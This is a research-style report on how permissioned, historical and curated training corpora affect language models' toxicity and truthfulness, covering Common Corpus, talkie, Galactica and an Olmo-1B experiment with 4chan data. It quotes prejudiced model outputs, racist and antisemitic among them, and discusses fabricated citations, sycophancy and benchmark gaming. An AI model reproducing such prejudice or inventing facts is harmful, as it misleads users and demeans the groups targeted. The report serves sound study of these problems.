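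PleIAs had a few reasons not to delete toxic passages. Permitted text is scarce, whereas a developer training on web text can discard everything doubtful and still have enough. Deletion also tends to remove text by or about minorities, and strict filters make this worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering training text at Perspective API scores as low as 0.05 and notes that the API's corrections for bias work best on higher scores. In scanned newspapers, a passage is often a strip of page with several stories on it, so deleting one story means deleting the others too. The passage about the Osage continues with a horse's grave in California and 40,000 destitute Jews stranded in Germany. Some toxic passages are also worth keeping for their arguments. One that scored 2 for race uses a slur while ridiculing white Southerners who thought manual work beneath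 them.

An experiment that added 4chan posts to a small model's training text suggests that keeping mildly toxic text may even help later. Rewriting also has a drawback that the paper does not take into account. Llama, which was trained on unlicensed web text, wrote the new passages, and the Common Pile's builders tried to exclude model-written text for that reason. PleIAs also used a Llama-based model to correct scanning errors, and on badly damaged pages that model in effect rewrites the text. As a result, a corpus of permissioned text contains some patterns from a model trained on unlicensed text.

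### Toxicity of the trained models

None of this shows that the treatment works. PleIAs asserts that removing toxic text would "undoubtedly" make models less toxic, but it left the evidence for its own method to future work. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and tested them on grammar, story completion and cause-and-effect reasoning in many languages, but not on toxicity. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one on the treated text and one on the original, and compare their toxicity.

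No published comparison supports the claim that KL3M models are less toxic. ALEA Institute's model cards, *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* and *kl3m-170m Model*, list "Empirically lower toxicity and bias" among the features but give no figures, test or comparison model. The claim is plausible because the models learned from US public-domain legal and government text. Given the prompt "Under this", the larger model continues with parties to a proceeding and eligible entities. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it chooses between at each step, is 2.0 on legal text and 18.3 on Wikipedia. A model this specialised may avoid insults simply because it turns most prompts into regulations, which would be little evidence about a general assistant trained on permitted text.

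Model size is another confound. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a test with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, showed that toxicity rose with model size up to a point. A model with 170 million parameters could therefore score as less toxic than a larger web-trained one just because it is smaller.

The only controlled figures come from safety tests run outside both projects by Nguyen and colleagues. On ToxiGen, the model trained on Common Corpus gave harmful replies slightly more often than the models trained on filtered web text or on Comma's corpus, as one would expect if old print makes a model more prejudiced. But the gap with the web corpus is only 2.6 points, and the same Common Corpus model complied least often with the openly harmful requests in AdvBench. ToxiGen's statements are also modern, so they may not bring out 19th-century attitudes. If a model did reply in the style of an 1880s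 newspaper, a classifier trained on web comments could misjudge the reply, just as it misjudged the bell inscription.

*DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts about as often as other popular base models, including Llama and Mistral. Its social biases were also similar, but it was worse at recognising toxic comments written by real people. The models differed in more than their data, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would give. It suggests that selecting web pages for quality does not by itself make a model less toxic. A permissioned model that matched these scores would be no worse than usual.

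Toxicity scores borrowed from older papers would not be a reliable baseline. For *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers scored one continuation per prompt, whereas Gehman and colleagues had drawn 25 and reported the worst. Meta's researchers also warned that they had no control over Perspective API, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Finding out whether Common Corpus makes models more toxic will require running the web-trained comparison model through the same test.

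### What permission changes

Text can enter the public domain because its copyright has expired or, in the United States, because the federal government wrote it. Common Corpus relies heavily on text with expired copyright, and KL3M on federal text. Public-domain text can therefore include both a newspaper's views on racial purity and a rule about aircraft maintenance. Bommarito and colleagues, who built KL3M to protect authors' rights, treat toxicity and copyright as separate questions, and the evidence supports them.

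Permission affects toxicity indirectly. It limits the supply of text, and PleIAs chose lenient thresholds partly to avoid deleting too much of it. Permission also let PleIAs release two million labelled passages for others to check. Most documents in Common Corpus carry a source and a licence, with a date where one is known, so a developer worried about old prejudices can drop everything before a chosen year without a classifier. Dropping all the old books and newspapers would leave about 1.1 trillion tokens, a quarter of them source code.

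## Talkie: a model trained on text from before 1931 and its web-trained twin

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text published before 1931. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released it in April 2026 with a twin trained using the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. If out-of-copyright text makes a model harder to align, the problem should be easiest to see in talkie, because all of its training text is old, while Comma and Common Corpus mix old text with newer material.

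In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask whether a model can predict events or reinvent discoveries from after its training text ends, and how much of what researchers believe about language models is true only of those trained on the web. They did not set out to study alignment or copyright. They collected 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright on anything older has expired.

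The corpus is permissioned but not documented, the reverse of Dolma. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that Levine has said the team will try to share the text, or at least the scripts to rebuild it. Willison calls models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text "vegan models" and thinks talkie's base model qualifies. The chat version doesn't quite qualify, because its training used Anthropic's models.

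### Scores on modern and period tests

The web-trained twin does better overall on standard benchmarks. The two models score about the same on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie does worse on knowledge. Many of the questions concern things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing those roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and scanning errors explain much of the remaining gap between the two models. Every page in the corpus began on paper, and software had to turn the scans into text. To measure the effect of scanning errors, the team trained models on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software and on the same texts transcribed by people. For a given amount of compute, the software transcriptions gave only 30 percent of the learning efficiency of the human ones, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning up the scanned text with simple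 pattern-matching rules raised this to about 70 percent. Newer scanning software built on AI models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages, so the team is building its own scanning software.

This loss comes from the quality of the text, not its copyright status. A federal regulation from last year is as free to use as an 1880 newspaper, but it doesn't need to be scanned.

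The wording of the tests matters too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had Claude rewrite HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent on the rewritten questions, and GPT-2's largest version fell from 48.2 to 41.2. Talkie scored about the same on both versions (51.2 and 52.3). Several points of a web-trained model's score on this test therefore come from the modern English, even when the activities are timeless.

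*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares talkie and its twin on a test that favours talkie, because the 866 questions come from texts published between 1831 and 1930, 187 in all. Each question names a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong or anachronistic alternatives.

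| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing to fit a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Web twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |

Talkie scores 10 points higher than its web-trained twin on knowledge when period reference books are the standard. Its lead in the other two columns is partly due to style, because the answers there are longer and a model trained on modern text may assign authentic old prose such a low probability that the model scores below chance.

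None of this measures alignment, but it shows why comparing the twins' alignment would be difficult. TruthfulQA and ToxiGen are modern tests, so a difference between the twins on either could come from unfamiliar wording or subjects more than from honesty or prejudice. The twins' training texts also differ in scanning noise, subject and who got to write, as well as in date. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), who used talkie for a psychology study in *Time Machine Experiments*, concede that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

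### Facts from after the cutoff

Talkie learned a little about events after 1930, though its training data was meant to exclude later text. When the team asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had already learned about these, and the 13-billion version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text gets into the training data when a library catalogue misdates a modern document, or when an old book includes a modern introduction or footnotes. The team had trained a classifier to catch documents containing phrases too modern for 1930, but it missed some.

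One check on such leakage is how improbable the model finds a description of a later event:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. So the cutoff is mostly real, though an average can hide individual leaks. Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking Talkie's chat version directly about 1,025 later events. It showed some knowledge of 0.9 percent of them under lenient marking, and of almost none when it also had to give the right year.

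Luo's team built their own model, TypewriterLM, from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. Later text leaked into this model's training data too, and the team traced two cases to the catalogue, which can date a journal by the year the series began. Decades of later volumes were therefore included, and the model produced text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Searching for late dates in the text doesn't solve this, because older documents can contain them too. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a project that trained small models on Polish print from 1800 to 1918, found an encyclopedia in which the scanner had misread 1289 as 1989, and a loan from 1908 with repayments running to 1968.

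Leaked values matter more for alignment than leaked facts, and they are much harder to find. Luo and colleagues warn that social attitudes from after 1913 could enter their model without any of their tests detecting them. If talkie gives a tolerant answer about race, that answer could come from a 1920s reformer, an editor's footnote from the 1970s or the post-training.

### An assistant made from etiquette manuals

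Ordinary instruction data would have taught talkie modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas of what a chatbot is, so Levine and colleagues built their own post-training in three steps.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs extracted from old books with a regular structure: etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. An encyclopedia entry, for instance, converts easily into a question and answer. One of the books was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859.

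For preference training, the team next generated prompts asking talkie to summarise documents, answer direct requests or keep up a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's replies, and a method called direct preference optimisation then made the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less so. Talkie wrote new replies as training went on, so the judgements kept addressing its current faults. On prompts held back from training, Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

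Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with talkie, and the team fine-tuned talkie on the better ones to correct remaining minor flaws.

Talkie had read almost nothing about computers, but it learned, up to a point, to act as a computer assistant. Its rating is probably too high, since the same judge was used for both training and scoring. Luo and colleagues ran a more independent test, using 263 prompts from IFEval that would have made sense to a reader of the period. Talkie followed 22.6 percent of the individual instructions under strict scoring. That is only slightly above the best of the much smaller models in the MixtureVitae team's tests, which is poor for a model of talkie's size, even allowing for the different selection of prompts.

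Nobody has put the twin through the same steps, so it is unclear whether the old text caused the low score. Scanning noise or thin post-training could explain it just as well. talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a chat version of talkie but only a base version of the twin.

Post-training lowered talkie's score on one measure and raised its scores on others, some by a lot. In the *Chronologic* results above, accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 44.0 percent for the base version to 25.1 percent for the chat version. That test measures only the probabilities the model assigns. When Underwood and colleagues let both versions write freely, the chat version did slightly better on knowledge and scored 32.9 for writing in context, compared with 12.6 for the base version. On Luo's questions about events before the cutoff, the share of fully correct answers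 rose from 2.9 to 34.5 percent. The base model probably had much of this knowledge already but tended to ramble when asked a question.

### Steering talkie to a date

Training a model only on old text does not guarantee answers from a particular year. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen argues that the etiquette manuals used in fine-tuning pulled the chat version back towards the Victorian era, although the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. He expects that fine-tuning the same base model on court records or apothecary manuals would give it quite different manners. This is one user's impression, but it fits the pattern in sycophancy, where post-training can outweigh a great deal of pretraining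 text.

Modern models are better at writing in the style of a given period. When Underwood and colleagues asked for text from a stated year, talkie's answers sounded on average 12.6 years too late, while those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were off by 4.0 years. GPT-6 Astra also scored 71.4 for writing in context, more than twice talkie's score. This would fit the theory that a model is easier to steer when it has seen the alternatives, since talkie has seen no modern text to contrast with the past. But GPT-6 Astra is also far more capable in general, which alone might explain the difference. Talkie's web-trained twin would be a much fairer comparison, but Underwood's team tested it only on probabilities.

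Changing talkie's internal activations can alter its behaviour. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen turned single neurons up or down and asked the model "Who are you?" The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Codex, an AI model from OpenAI, selected 42 of the published replies for being surprising, specific and readable. Replies chosen that way provide little evidence about whether anyone could steer talkie usefully.

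### The judge's modern habits

An AI judge can change a model without writing any of its training text, because the traits the judge tends to prefer become more common during preference training, whether or not anyone asked for them. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie wrote in listicles, a habit it is unlikely to have learned from text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. They hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges.

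If the judge can pass on a habit of using lists, it may also pass on politeness, caution or modern views about race, so the chat version is weak evidence about how old text affects an assistant. The judge also introduces some influence from unpermissioned text, as Llama did for PleIAs.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM with a stricter rule. Every word of a response had to belong to the set

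V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the vocabulary of the historical passage *p* behind the response, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any response that broke the rule. For one version of the model, Claude Opus wrote questions to go with 1,000 such responses and people checked them. For the other, the researchers trained their own 1913 model to write the questions, which gave them 287,860 pairs.

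The version with more data was not significantly worse than talkie on three of IFEval's four measures, although talkie has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text. The version trained on the small set was worse on all four. So a model can reach talkie's modest level of instruction-following without a modern judge rating its replies. Modern preferences could still have influenced both versions, because a language model ranked or filtered their training examples, and a rule about vocabulary cannot prevent it from favouring some opinions over others.

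### Leaving period prejudice in place

Talkie has produced bigoted answers. In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), Polay, Farr and Jack, three doctoral students who work on AI and historical archives, asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was no, followed by "Black and white should be kept separate." They also quote an answer that described women as intellectually inferior to men. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often talkie produces such answers or whether the twin would do better.

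Kocur did try to measure how often the Polish models produce prejudiced text. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters produced the stock figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one, with 349 million, imitated a demographic study with invented numbers, setting 700,000 foreign Jews against 82,000 in the whole province. Because that prompt is very likely to elicit antisemitism, Kocur also took 2,577 neutral prompts from documents that mention no ethnic, national or religious group. The larger model brought up such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 percent). Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

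Together the figures imply that about 1 percent of continuations from neutral prompts were prejudiced, though with so few readings the true rate could be several times lower or higher. Automatic scoring did not help, because when five modern language models applied Kocur's written definition of prejudice to an earlier batch of continuations, the highest rate they gave was 6.3 times the lowest. Anyone scoring talkie for toxicity will face the same difficulty, as well as the known failures of web-trained classifiers on old print.

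Kocur doesn't think developers should train the prejudice out. Polish print of the period contained plenty of antisemitism, and a historian needs a model that reflects it. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), who trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on text from 1800 to 1875, go further. In *TIMECAPSULE*, they argue that a model that refuses to produce racist or imperialist text is useless for studying racism and empire. They call their policy "archival honesty" and regard modern safety training as falsifying the record. Leaving the prejudice in lets them study it, and they show, for example, that the model represents "progress" and "dominion" as closely related words. Talkie's makers also decided not to sanitise their corpus, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*.

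Polay and colleagues reply that the corpus was skewed from the start, because well-off white men wrote most of what got printed, libraries digitised only some of that, and handwritten sources are missing altogether. Grigorian and Yaghoobian's own count supports this, since masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one in the TimeCapsule corpus. When talkie's makers described safety training as putting a "thumb on the scale", Polay and colleagues answered that the choice of data had already biased the model. They also object to the chat format, because a casual user may mistake one narrow group's opinion for what everybody thought in 1930.

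The case for leaving prejudice in place seems strong for a base model that researchers use alongside its documentation, but it is much weaker for talkie's chat version. Claude has already chosen between thousands of that version's possible replies, so it is hardly an untouched record of 1930, even though the team asked Claude about instruction-following and not opinions. Kocur's approach is roughly right. He releases the weights with a warning and recommends against any public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what users are talking to.

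After the release, the team added a filter to talkie's public demo. The filter, a separate model from the Qwen3Guard family, checks both users' messages and talkie's replies, and hides flagged replies behind a "Show it anyway" button. It catches the answer about the Black professor. The filter doesn't make talkie itself any less prejudiced, so it offers no evidence on whether such a model is easy or hard to align.

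Contact with these attitudes may usefully weaken the common belief that past generations were more moral than our own. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict whether the model would call various situations good, bad or neither. Afterwards, the talkie group held that belief less strongly than the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie's moral judgements are evidently different enough for ordinary users to notice. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the old text, because GPT-5.5 also had far more training of every kind.

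### Comparisons still to be made

No published study appears to have compared talkie with its twin for toxicity, honesty, sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, although the weights of both are public. The most useful experiment would give the two base models identical post-training, without a modern judge, and then test them on questions written for both periods. Besides prejudice and scanning noise, one large difference would remain, because the twin was trained on text about AI and talkie almost certainly wasn't.

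Levine and colleagues also planned a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. It does not appear to have come out, and the *Chronologic* tests, published in September, include only the 13-billion-parameter models. The team estimates that well over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

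## Galactica: a curated scientific corpus and honesty

Galactica is a family of language models that Meta trained mainly on scientific papers and released in November 2022. It is the closest thing to a historical test of whether good sources make a model honest. The corpus was curated but not permissioned, because Meta chose text for its scientific value and did not select by licence. Meta kept to sources that anyone can read for free, but such text is not always free to reuse. Galactica's results are therefore evidence about the content of training text, not about permission.

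### A corpus of papers

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) chose what went into their training corpus instead of using an uncurated web crawl. Of the corpus's 106 billion tokens, 83 percent came from 48 million papers, 6.9 percent from code, 6.5 percent from reference material, 2 percent from scientific databases and only 1 percent from filtered web pages. By contrast, according to the paper, half the training text of PaLM, a Google model from the same year, was social media conversation. The Galactica models had between 125 million and 120 billion parameters and were trained on the corpus for just over four passes.

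On 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Galactica's continuations had far lower toxicity scores on average than those of the other models tested, even after toxic prompts. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, and a neutral model would score 50 percent. The largest Galactica scored 60.5 percent, compared with 67.2 for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT, Meta's own general model.

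Academic papers rarely contain toxic language, so Galactica's low toxicity score is unsurprising. As with KL3M, though, the score may only reflect the model's tendency to continue any prompt in its specialist style.

### Truthfulness scores close to guessing

The team also ran the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model must pick the one correct answer from a list.

| Model | Parameters | Correct |
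|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 21% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 19% |
| Galactica | 125 million to 6.7 billion (three models) | 19% |
| Galactica | 30 billion | 24% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 26% |

The largest Galactica model scored 26 percent, which is poor but better than both of the larger general models. Since the corpus was so carefully chosen, Taylor and colleagues inferred that "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task."

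*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an average of 4.12 false answers per question, so guessing at random among those and the one correct answer would succeed about a fifth of the time. The general models and the three smallest Galactica models scored roughly at that level.

The inference is reasonable but limited. If web misconceptions were the only obstacle, a model that had read almost no web pages should have done much better than guessing. But Galactica may have known little about the everyday subjects in the test, and its builders advise against using it for general knowledge. Curation could have removed the misconceptions without supplying the right answers, leaving the model to guess. Galactica's score did rise with model size, whereas larger models in the 2021 results were generally less truthful. This favours curation,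 but the training text also included 256,886 multiple-choice prompts, and the team did not separate their effect from that of the papers.

TruthfulQA itself also has flaws. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, just from how the answers are written. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* responded with a version that offers one correct and one false answer, matched for length and format where possible. *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, including negations, hedging and word count, still help to tell true answers from false ones in the new version. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

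These flaws mostly cast doubt on high scores, and Galactica's score was not high. But its lead over OPT is only 5 points, and a model trained on cautious academic writing could gain that much by choosing hedged answers.

### Three days in public

According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and took it down on the 17th. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that users had found the model crediting real researchers with nonexistent papers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on several subjects and found that its output was always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Meta said it had "paused the demo".

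*The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation, reports that when academics asked Galactica about their own fields, it used the right jargon but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. The article suggests that the corpus may have contributed to Galactica's overconfidence, because published papers lean towards certainty and positive results. If so, curation made the false answers harder to spot. Critics also reported that the model produced hate speech, although the demo's filter was strict enough to return nothing for "racism" or "AIDS".

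People posted the worst answers they got, so we can't estimate an error rate from the episode. The paper's citation tests come closer to measuring one. The team took 1,869 places where a paper cites another and asked the model to supply the reference. The largest Galactica named the right paper 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the best search system they tried. A wrong reference may be a real paper that the writer didn't cite rather than an invented one. Still, the model was wrong almost two times in three, so it will mislead anyone who trusts its references without checking them.

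Meta acknowledges in the model card *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts".

### Repeating an error and inventing a fact

TruthfulQA and the demo exposed two different kinds of falsehood. A model that warns of arthritis from cracking knuckles is repeating something that people really wrote. Removing the documents that contain the error should help, and so does post-training, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. But nobody had written about Galactica's imaginary papers, so there was no bad document to remove. (Sycophancy is a separate failure of honesty.)

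Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why a base model invents facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to classify them as true or false, by accepting those it rates above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If true and false statements are impossible to tell apart, this classifier will make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output must then be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some small corrections.

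Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has never read the date cannot tell it from the 364 others. How often a model faces such gaps depends on how much the training text left out, which a method of Alan Turing's can estimate. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a tenth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people mentioned only once, then roughly a tenth of further statements will concern people the model has never read about.

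For facts of this kind, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output exceed the probability threshold. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability.

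### What happens when the corpus shrinks

A hypothetical corpus has 100 million birthday statements, in which 10 million people appear once each and 9 million appear ten times each. If we keep a random tenth of the statements, 1 million of the people who appeared once remain. Of those who appeared ten times, 39 percent (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), or about 3.5 million people, are left with exactly one mention. We assume that the model is perfectly calibrated.

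| | Full corpus | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday statements | 100 million | 10 million |
| People mentioned exactly once | 10 million | 4.5 million |
| Once-seen share (s) | 10% | 45% |
| Minimum error rate | 8% | 40% |

The smaller corpus contains fewer facts that appear only once, but they make up a much larger share of it, because facts that used to appear often have become rare. The minimum error rate rises fivefold even though every remaining statement is true.

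The outcome depends on how the developer shrinks the corpus. If the developer drops everyone mentioned only once, s falls to zero and the bound no longer implies any errors about the people who remain. The model has no information about the people dropped, but the bound doesn't cover questions about them. If the developer instead keeps one statement per person, s rises to 100 percent.

In a permissioned corpus, how often a fact recurs matters more than the amount of text, and a developer can count recurrences only if the corpus is documented. Exam knowledge recurs in many textbooks and papers, which may be why Comma performed competitively on MMLU. Recall of minor public figures' birthdays is more likely to suffer.

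### Assumptions behind the bound

The theorem describes a simplified world in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text is free of errors and always states each fact in the same way, and people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or varies its wording. The theorem does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

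Calibration is the assumption a developer can most easily break on purpose. Ordinary pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, so base models tend to be calibrated. An assistant doesn't have to be calibrated, and one that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can avoid inventing anything. According to Kalai and colleagues, assistants keep guessing because guessing scores better on the usual tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold and setting the penalty for errors to match it. At a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer would gain one point and a wrong answer would lose nine.

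The bound probably doesn't explain Galactica's fake references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presented an earlier version of the theorem, notes that references to articles and books usually occur more than once in training text, so there is no statistical need to invent them. Limited capacity is a more likely cause, because accuracy on the test of references in context rose from 7.1 percent for the smallest Galactica model to 36.6 percent for the largest, although all of them were trained on the same corpus.

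Experiments support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used 10,000 statements about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The models also became less calibrated, which lowers the bound. In further tests, repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy. The repetition makes a model overconfident about a few facts it has learned well, so it guesses less often. Repeating everything equally does not have this effect in the simple models, because the relative counts stay the same.

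Removing rare facts from training data can make a model worse at discovery, which matters particularly for scientific models. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once, then tested whether the models could produce correct results from after their knowledge cutoffs. In both fields, models trained on more of these facts made more correct discoveries. Their explanation is that true new ideas and fabrications both come from the probability a model gives to statements it has never read. If half of the plausible unseen statements are true, a model can be expected to produce one falsehood for every discovery. Pruning a corpus until the model stops guessing would therefore also leave it with few new ideas to propose.

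### Quoting sources instead of recalling them

Galactica had to answer from memory, but its builders already thought that fine-grained facts would need retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models that use retrieval, which PleIAs trained on Common Corpus and which have about 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They support each statement with a literal quotation from the supplied passages, so a reader can check it against the source.

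To teach this, the team continued training the base models on 3.1 million exercises made from Common Corpus. Each exercise has a question, up to ten passages, a worked analysis and an answer with quotations. In about 5 percent of the exercises, the team swapped in an unrelated question, so that the right response was to decline. They also varied the number of passages, because early models trained on a fixed number sometimes hallucinated the missing ones when given fewer.

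Both models beat others of their size on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from at least two passages. They were comparable to models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA but did less well on MuSiQue, a harder test of the same kind. These scores measure whether the final answers were correct, not whether the quotations were accurate or fairly chosen.

These results are better evidence for the training method than for the permissioned corpus. The rival models had no comparable training in quotation, and Langlais and colleagues did not give the same exercises to a web-trained base model. Google's Gemma models also wrote the questions, analyses and answers in the exercises, and a Gemma model graded the tests.

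The models are also still weak at saying when their sources lack an answer. One model was given passages about the chess player Magnus Carlsen that never mentioned a wife, then asked who his wife was. It recounted his biography instead of replying that the passages did not include this information. Langlais and colleagues report that this tendency persists in the released version. Even if every sentence of such a reply included an accurate quotation, the user would not learn that the answer was missing.

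## Olmo-1B with 4chan data: toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Galactica's corpus of papers produced an unusually polite base model, but developers also need to know how a model responds to correction. Li and colleagues tested this in a paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model from Ai2, on a filtered web corpus plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text wrote more toxic text than the others, but after treatment they wrote less. Neither source was permissioned, so the experiment provides evidence about the content of training text but no direct evidence about licences.

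### Why a rare concept may be hard to remove

The explanation depends on entanglement, the largest overlap between one concept's direction and any other's. The measure ignores sign, because pushing activations along one of two opposite directions moves them just as far along the other. If three directions in a plane are spread evenly, each overlaps the others by 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the first two overlap by 0.94, but the third overlaps them by only 0.17. A network can therefore give one concept a direction that overlaps little with any other, but doing so crowds other concepts together.

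Some crowding is unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs, counting each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/M. The self-pairs supply N of that total. The other N(N − 1) pairs must supply the rest, so their average squared overlap is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that. With the toy experiment's 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, the total is 36 and the self-pairs supply 12, which leaves 24 for the other 132 pairs:

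largest overlap ≥ √(24/132) = √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

The 12 patterns came from three simple random processes that stepped through the same four symbols by different rules. Li and colleagues made one process rare in the training text and trained the network ten times on each mixture. The common patterns overlapped by about 0.8, far above the limit, so they were nowhere near evenly spread. The rare patterns overlapped more.

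By analogy, a model trained on filtered text may store toxicity along nearly the same direction as something common and harmless. The analogy is plausible, and other work has linked how often facts appear in training text to how simply a model represents them. But in a real model, where nobody knows how many concepts there are to compare, the researchers used linear probes and did not report how entangled toxicity was.

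### Adding 4chan to a fixed amount of web text

The main experiment used six training mixtures. Each contained the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a filtered snapshot of Common Crawl from 2019. Posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of each mixture. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Keeping the amount of C4 constant avoided a common problem in filtering experiments, the loss of useful text. But it also meant that the models with 4chan data trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens.

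The extra text had little effect on general ability. At equal token counts, scores on the MMLU exam ranged from 31.2 to 32.8 percent, and the average over eight other tests was 51 or 52 percent for every mixture.

Style is a more serious confound. 4chan posts are informal conversation as well as abuse, and the study didn't train a comparison model on extra polite forum posts. Some of the benefit may come from conversation in general. If so, the problem with a permissioned corpus like Comma's would be its shortage of everyday conversation rather than its lack of insults.

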